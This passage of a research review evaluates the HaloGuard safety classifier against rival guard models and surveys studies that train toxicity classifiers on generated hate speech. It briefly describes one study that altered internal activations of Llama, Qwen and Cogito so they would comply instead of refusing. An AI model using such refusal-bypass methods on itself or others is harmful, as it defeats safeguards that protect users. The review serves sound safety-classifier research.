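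If most twins take the viewpoint of a scholar or investigator, the classifier could still learn to treat words such as "detect" and "history" as signs of safety instead of judging intent. It might then pass a harmful request in scholarly wording, or flag a café owner's ordinary complaint about fake reviews. Sangameswaran and colleagues guard against this by rejecting harmful requests disguised as history or fiction when they generate the harmless twins, but they do not test how well this works.

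### Scores against other guard models

The table gives F1 scores in percent for five tests that contain both harmful and harmless prompts. The last column is the unweighted average of the five scores.

| Guard model | ToxicChat | OpenAI set | Aegis | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 4B | 84.5 | 87.4 | 88.0 | 89.2 | 96.2 | 89.1 |
| HaloGuard 0.8B | 83.5 | 83.7 | 86.7 | 87.9 | 95.9 | 87.5 |
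| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 71.5 | 74.1 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 88.1 | 82.1 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 75.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 86.8 | 81.6 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68.9 | 68.8 | 91.4 | 86.1 | 88.9 | 80.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | 70.8 | 72.1 | 89.4 | 80.7 | 88.9 | 80.4 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 72.9 | 80.5 | 69.0 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 69.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 51.3 | 73.5 | 67.8 | 70.6 | 73.0 | 67.2 |

The official average also includes HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, which contain only harmful prompts and on which most of these models score close to 100%. On that average, HaloGuard 0.8B scores 90.9% and PolyGuard-Qwen scores 87.0%. Leaving out these two benchmarks widens HaloGuard's lead from 3.9 to 5.5 percentage points.

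On average, HaloGuard 0.8B misses 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless ones. For the 4B version, one table in the paper gives 7.7% misses and 4.7% false alarms, but another gives 9.6% and 3.5%, so it is unclear which kind of error the larger model reduces. The paper doesn't report either rate for rival models or for ToxicChat alone.

HaloGuard 0.8B leads the best rival on ToxicChat by 7.9 points, but its training data drew partly on ToxicChat. The generator imitates the style of real prompts, including 5,082 queries from ToxicChat's training half, and the team also used imported queries directly as difficult training examples. HaloGuard's 83.5% should therefore be compared with the results of models trained on ToxicChat, and it is about level with the best of them, LR-Guard. The training parts of WildGuardMix and both Aegis datasets were also sources. Only the OpenAI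 set is not listed as a source, and on that set the 0.8B version leads by 2.7 points and the 4B version by 6.4.

The rivals' scores may also come from different test conditions. WildGuard's figures match those in its own paper to the decimal, so Astroware probably copied published results instead of running the models. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) ran 35 guard models, not including HaloGuard, in one setup and got much lower ToxicChat scores: 58% for Qwen3Guard 8B, 43.5% for WildGuard and 26% for Llama Guard 4. They used all 5,083 test queries and warn that a low score can result from the way their program queries a model. The differences in scores between setups are larger than HaloGuard's lead.

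HaloGuard's threshold may also give it an advantage. Astroware's model card, *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B*, reports scores at a tuned threshold of 0.65. If Astroware tuned the threshold on these tests, the comparison favours HaloGuard over rivals that use their default settings.

### Evidence on the twins and the amount of data

No experiment trains HaloGuard without the harmless twins or with less data, so the separate effect of the pairs is unknown. HaloGuard also differs from its rivals in its rules, base model, style imitation and amount of data, any of which could explain its scores.

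There is some indirect evidence. The early version that flagged Chinese small talk shows that leaving out harmless counterparts can cause severe over-refusal, though the misleading cue there was the script, not the subject. Sharma and colleagues found that adding a list of harmless subjects to their rules significantly improved their classifiers, and that with more training data the classifiers detected more harmful requests at a fixed false-alarm rate.

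Oblakov and colleagues also pair harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same subject, such as drugs and pharmacology. When they replaced an early dataset with one that combined selected sources with these pairs, the false alarm rate on harmless English prompts fell from 59.1% to 15.3%. Because the sources also changed, the pairs may explain only part of the drop.

Astroware built its first guard model, *Halo4B-guard-alpha*, by fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on an earlier set of rule-generated data. Average F1 rose only from 85.8% to 86.5%, so such data may add little to a model already trained on a large safety dataset.

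### When the rules and the test disagree

HaloGuard's rules concern requests for harmful help. A user who only swears at the chatbot isn't requesting anything, so Astroware intends such messages to score as safe. ToxicChat counts offensive messages as toxic, so its annotators would probably have labelled many of the same messages toxic. Where they did, HaloGuard loses recall on ToxicChat by following its rules. Sangameswaran and colleagues left out RTP-LX, a multilingual test of toxic language, because of this mismatch, but kept ToxicChat.

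Other guard models have the same problem. ShieldGemma's policy does not cover copyright violations, phishing or psychological manipulation, all of which HarmBench includes. On a test built around HarmBench, *HoloAegis* (2026) found that the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma gave a harmful prompt a higher score than a harmless one 34% of the time, when random scores would give 50%. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. *PGuard* (2026) counts it as unsafe when comparing guard models, but a tester could just as well count it as safe, which would change the model's score.

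To estimate how much such disagreements matter, Sangameswaran and colleagues reviewed 1,420 of HaloGuard's errors against its own rules. They attributed 77% of the misses but only 3% of the false alarms to wrong labels in the test. For example, they consider the prompts "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination" wrongly labelled as harmful. Correcting the labels lowers the 0.8B version's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1% and its false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 3.2%, and raises its F1 from 90.9% to 95.3%.

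The examples are convincing, but the correction can only raise HaloGuard's scores, because the review covered only prompts where HaloGuard's answer differed from the test's label. If the test labels harmless jokes as harmful, HaloGuard has probably flagged some of them too, and those answers were counted as correct even though they would be false alarms under its own rules. The paper calls the corrected scores a conservative estimate, but they would be one only if the review had also included a sample of the answers counted as correct.

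### Why an outside test is still needed

A more basic objection to judging HaloGuard by its own rules is that Astroware wrote the rules, had models generate and check the prompts, and judged the errors. If the rules overlook a type of harm, the training data and the company's own test will both lack it, and a reviewer who follows the rules will count a miss as correct. ToxicChat's labels are debatable, but nobody at Astroware wrote its queries or decided its labels, so its mistakes are unlikely to be the same as Astroware's.

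HaloGuard showed a serious fault on an outside test, PolyGuardPrompts, which covers 17 languages and consists largely of translated WildGuardMix prompts. The table shows the 0.8B version's errors by language group, in percent.

| Language group | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3 | 22.1 |
| European and Semitic | 1.0 | 16.2 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 1.4 | 22.5 |
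| Indic | 5.8 | 68.5 |
| Southeast Asian | 8.7 | 62.7 |

These group figures almost certainly come from PolyGuardPrompts, although the paper presents them as an internal evaluation whose average happens to match the PolyGuardPrompts result. Averaging them with equal weight for each of the 17 languages in PolyGuardPrompts gives exactly that result. If they do come from that test, "Indic" means only Hindi and "Southeast Asian" means only Thai.

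HaloGuard flags about two thirds of harmless prompts in these two languages, although its training data include harmless twins in both. A disagreement about policy cannot explain this, because it would cause about as many false alarms in the other languages. Sangameswaran and colleagues attribute the problem to a shortage of harmful training examples in the two language groups, but their own figures contradict this, since 28.7% of the Indic and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian prompts are harmful, compared with 25.4% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Such a shortage would also normally lead a classifier to flag fewer prompts.

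The English row also casts doubt on the main comparison. PolyGuardPrompts has about 1,700 items per language, close to the 1,725 in WildGuard's test, so its English part is probably the WildGuard test. HaloGuard 0.8B has an F1 of 87.1% on the English part, but 95.9% on WildGuard in the main comparison. Different thresholds could account for this 8.8-point gap. If they do, the choice of threshold affects the score by more than HaloGuard's 7.0-point lead over the best rival on WildGuard.

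## Generated hate speech as training data: mixed results

Researchers were training toxicity classifiers on generated hate speech before chatbots became common, when most of these classifiers screened social media posts. *Towards Hate Speech Detection at Large via Deep Generative Modeling* (2020) used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write 100,000 hateful and 100,000 harmless texts for each of five datasets. Adding these texts to the training data consistently improved detection.

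Some of the texts that GPT-2 generated as hate speech were not hateful. Wullach, Adler and Minkov (2021), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, therefore trained a classifier on the original examples and kept a generated text only if its predicted probability of being hateful passed a threshold of 0.7. This removed about two thirds of the generated hate speech.

### GPT-3 Curie on six datasets

A study presented in 2024 at TRAC, a workshop on online threats, aggression and cyberbullying, took the same approach with GPT-3 Curie, a later OpenAI model that the company has since retired. The researchers generated texts for six toxicity datasets, filtered them with a classifier trained on the original data, and tested three uses:

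- **Original and generated texts together**, to see whether more data helps.
- **Generated texts for the rare class only**, to see whether they can correct an imbalance between toxic and harmless examples.
- **Generated texts alone**, to see whether they can replace the original data.

The generated texts did not improve classification on the hate speech datasets, but they did help with patronising and condescending language, such as a remark about how grateful poor families are for the smallest gift.

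The researchers' explanation is that Curie's safety training limits how hateful its texts can be. This fits the better result on patronising language, which is usually polite. But Curie probably had little safety training. A question on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine-tuning only available for 'base models'?*, quotes the company's documentation, which describes the version of Curie that customers could fine-tune as an original model without any instruction-following training. Such models rarely refuse, so if Curie's hate speech was too mild, the cause was probably something else.

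The filter is one possible explanation. Suppose the original classifier gives a generated text a 0.95 probability of being hateful. The text passes, but its cross-entropy loss is only 0.05, so the classifier would learn little from it beyond what it learned from the original data. A text with a new coded insult might get a probability of 0.2. Its loss would be 1.61, so the classifier could learn much more from it, but the filter discards it. The filter cannot distinguish such a text from a harmless one mislabeled as hateful, because both get low scores.

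This cannot be the whole explanation either, since Wullach and colleagues used the same kind of filter and still improved their classifiers. In HarmAug, Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by using a separate, larger guard model to label the generated prompts.

### Refusals and repetition in later generators

Safety training does limit some later models. In *ToxiLab*, Hui, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked open models to write political content and hate speech, then measured what share of the texts were valid examples. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, at least 85% of the political texts were valid, but at most 10% of the hate speech texts were. Gemma refused to write any hate speech, while at least 85% of the hate speech texts from Mistral and Vicuna were valid.

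Even a model that complies with requests for hate speech produces duplicates. In one batch of 1,454 hateful texts from Mistral, 5.9% were duplicates. In a batch twice as large, 13.3% were, compared with 1.8% of the harmless texts. If Mistral were drawing at random from a fixed stock of hateful texts, these rates would imply a stock of about 10,000 to 12,000, and roughly two thirds of a batch of 30,000 would be duplicates. This is a crude approximation, but it shows why generating ten times as much text may add far less than ten times as much information.

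Hui and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral on 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless texts and trained a small classifier on the texts it generated. Their hate speech dataset has about 21,000 texts. The classifier's F1 on hate speech was 60.8% with texts from the original Mistral and 62.8% with texts from GPT-4. It was between 54.0% and 59.0% when Mistral had been fine-tuned on hate speech alone, and 67.2% after five passes over a mixture of hateful, violent and sexual texts.

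More training did not always help. On self-harm, which the mixture did not include, F1 fell from 59.3% after one pass to 54.1% after five. Hui and colleagues report overfitting in some later passes, along with phrases that recur word for word. They give no score for a classifier trained without generated texts, so their results show which generator works better but not whether adding generated texts helps.

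Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, altered the internal activations of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Cogito so that the models would comply instead of refusing, and had them rewrite neutral sentences as toxic ones. They used the resulting pairs to train a model for detoxification, which means rewriting toxic text politely. Detoxification is a different task from classification, but the experiment allows a direct comparison between generated toxic sentences and those written by people.

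The model trained on human data scored 0.481 out of 1 on a combined measure of politeness, preserved meaning and fluency. Models trained on generated versions of sentences from the same dataset scored between 0.428 and 0.459. When the generators started from negative film reviews instead, the models scored between 0.322 and 0.362.

Pletenev and colleagues attribute the weaker results to a narrow vocabulary. The human data contain 390 different insults, and the generated sets contain between 293 and 386. The larger Qwen3 model used one swear word 15,413 times, while the most frequent one in the human data appears 6,080 times. But the number of different insults does not predict the scores well. The best-scoring generated set has only 310, and a set with 386 scored 0.338. For the film reviews, loss of meaning seems to matter more, since similarity to the original sentence fell from 0.634 with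 human data to between 0.472 and 0.559. Removing refusals did not make the generated text as useful as human text.

### A thousand posts and seven targeted groups

Casula and Tonelli (2025), in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*, examined a case where augmentation should be most useful, adding about 30,000 texts to only 1,000 posts from a collection of 35,243. Versions of Llama 3.1, OPT and T5 generated some of the texts, which were filtered by a classifier trained on the same 1,000 posts. Easy Data Augmentation produced the others by replacing words with synonyms and randomly inserting, swapping or deleting words.

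The table shows F1 scores (%) for hateful posts, averaged over five runs. The Llama column is for the base model, prompted with three example posts about the relevant group.

| Group targeted | 1,000 posts | Posts repeated | Random edits | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 63.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 | 67.8 |
| Race | 69.6 | 74.0 | 77.1 | 76.7 |
| Origin | 49.7 | 56.8 | 58.2 | 57.8 |
| Sexuality | 75.6 | 78.7 | 80.6 | 80.1 |
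| Religion | 48.5 | 57.1 | 60.1 | 58.9 |
| Disability | 69.8 | 73.2 | 79.9 | 77.4 |
| Age | 54.5 | 55.5 | 58.9 | 62.0 |
| All posts | 65.2 | 65.3 | 71.4 | 70.1 |

Random edits scored higher than every language model for every group except age, but the margins are small. The best generator overall, the instruction-tuned version of Llama, reached 70.9%, and runs vary by one to two points, so the result is closer to a tie than a win for the edits. It is still unfavorable to language models because they cost far more to run.

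The gains also differ by group. With Llama's texts, F1 rose by 10.4 points for religion but only 4.3 for gender. Repeating the real posts raised the score for religion by 8.6 points, so most of the 10.4-point gain was not due to new text.

The quality of the generated texts mattered surprisingly little. Annotators found that the texts T5 generated when prompted with examples but no target group were entirely nonsensical. The filter had kept 15,000 of them as hateful, and the classifier trained with them scored 70.0%, less than a point below the one trained with the best generator's texts. The gain from these texts is therefore very unlikely to have come from learning new kinds of hate speech.

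The F1 gain may instead come from a larger share of hateful texts in the training data. About a quarter of the posts in the collection are hateful, compared with half of the added texts in many of the setups. Training on a larger hateful share makes a classifier flag more posts, which can raise F1 without improving how it ranks them. Repeating all 1,000 posts presumably left the share unchanged. Casula and Tonelli do not report AUPRC or repeat only the hateful posts, either of which would have tested this explanation.

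Edits had a clearer advantage on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences built from templates such as "I hate [IDENTITY]". For hate against women, F1 was 14.2% without augmentation, 29.7% with the best generator and 40.0% with edits. For hate against trans people, the figures were 10.1%, 24.0% and 48.5%. HateCheck sentences mostly name groups in neutral terms, while the original posts often use slurs, so the test measures how well a classifier handles a different style.

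### ToxiGAN and larger training sets

Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026), in *ToxiGAN*, avoid asking a safety-trained model for toxic text. They train a small generator for each type of toxicity in competition with a discriminator, a network that tries to recognise generated text. Llama 3.2 writes only neutral sentences, which show the generators what to move away from. Training alternates between two losses:

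toxicity loss = highest cosine similarity to a neutral sentence

authenticity loss = 1 − D(text)

Cosine similarity measures how close two sentences are in meaning, and D is the discriminator's probability that the text is a real example of the intended type. Lowering the first loss moves the text away from neutral content, and lowering the second makes it resemble real toxic posts.

The datasets contain about 16,000 tweets, 82,600 Discord messages, 21,200 Reddit comments and, in HateXplain, more than 16,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. The researchers used 80% of each for training and replaced half of that with augmented text, which left about 6,400 real tweets and 33,000 real Discord messages. The table gives F1 for the toxic classes in percent, first with BERT as the classifier and then with RoBERTa.

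| Training data | Tweets | Discord | HateXplain | Reddit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real half only | 68.1 / 71.2 | 26.7 / 29.2 | 34.6 / 39.6 | 46.5 / 45.6 | 44.0 / 46.4 |
| All real data | 69.7 / 72.5 | 28.5 / 30.7 | 37.7 / 42.6 | 49.7 / 49.4 | 46.4 / 48.8 |
| Random edits | 71.9 / 71.3 | 26.3 / 29.3 | 36.0 / 40.6 | 47.2 / 46.8 | 45.4 / 47.0 |
| Translation to German and back | 73.4 / 72.8 | 27.0 / 29.4 | 34.7 / 40.9 | 47.5 / 45.9 | 45.6 / 47.2 |
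| Mistral, five examples | 71.5 / 71.7 | 28.0 / 28.2 | 36.1 / 44.2 | 46.6 / 47.5 | 45.5 / 47.9 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.8 / 72.4 | 26.9 / 27.3 | 26.0 / 37.4 | 46.2 / 45.5 | 42.7 / 45.6 |
| GPT-4o | 72.6 / 73.4 | 27.5 / 28.7 | 29.3 / 39.1 | 46.2 / 46.6 | 43.9 / 47.0 |
| ToxiGAN | 72.2 / 72.8 | 29.7 / 31.0 | 36.9 / 41.6 | 47.8 / 48.3 | 46.7 / 48.4 |

ToxiGAN has the highest average of the augmentation methods. It beats training on half of the real data alone by 2.7 points with BERT and 2.0 with RoBERTa, and it beats the next best method by 1.1 points with BERT and 0.5 with RoBERTa. The paper doesn't report the spread of its scores, so the 0.5-point lead in particular could be due to chance. Adding back the other half of the real data raised the average by only 2.4 points with either classifier, which suggests that the training sets were already large enough that more examples, real or generated,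 would make little difference.

Training on texts generated by GPT-4o raised BERT's score on tweets by 4.5 points but lowered it on HateXplain by 5.3, which shows how much the result depends on the kind of toxicity. Li, Fillies and Paschke suspect that safety training makes the generated texts less hateful. One of their examples supports this. When asked for hate speech about religion, GPT-4o wrote "Allow Muslims to have unrestricted participation of Muslim women in politics." If this sentence is labeled toxic, it teaches a classifier to treat mentions of Muslims as a sign of hate.

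A more capable generator therefore does not necessarily produce better training data. Mistral, with 7 billion parameters and looser safety training, had a higher average than GPT-4o with both classifiers. In *AugmenToxic*, Bodaghi, Fung and Schmitt (2025) also adapted the generator to the task with reinforcement learning, and report better classifiers as a result. None of these studies uses a generator from late 2026, so the newest models may write more useful hate speech when they do not refuse.

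The amount of original data also seems to matter. Casula and Tonelli gained about six points when they started from 1,000 posts, while ToxiGAN's average gains were less than half that. Different datasets could explain the gap, but Li, Fillies and Paschke also varied the amount of real data within the Discord collection. ToxiGAN's advantage over repeating toxic messages was particularly clear when they kept only a quarter of that data.

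Generated examples don't help with a rare toxic class unless the generator can write that type of text. Only 6.7% of the Discord messages are toxic, and they fall into six types, one of which has 145 examples. With RoBERTa as the classifier, adding text from any of the language models tested lowered the score on this dataset, while adding text from ToxiGAN raised it by 1.8 points.

### From social media posts to chatbot queries

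These scores are weak evidence of how much generated data would help on ToxicChat, because models trained on social media transfer poorly to it. Hate speech is often recognisable by its words, and a generator that avoids slurs will write poor examples of it. Harmful queries can be polite, which may make them easier for a cautious generator to write. This may partly explain why 200 generated queries helped on ToxicChat when tens of thousands of generated posts added little to some hate speech datasets. The lower score with GPT-4o-mini in that experiment suggests that caution can still be a problem when generating queries.

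Most of the social media tests use held-out posts from the same collection as the training data, so they do not measure performance on unfamiliar text. HateCheck comes closer to measuring this, but its template sentences, like social media posts, do not resemble chatbot queries.

The social media studies suggest that random edits of existing texts would be a useful control for generated texts in experiments with chatbot queries. HarmAug's prompts beat such edits on ToxicChat, but the experiment with 200 queries did not include this control.
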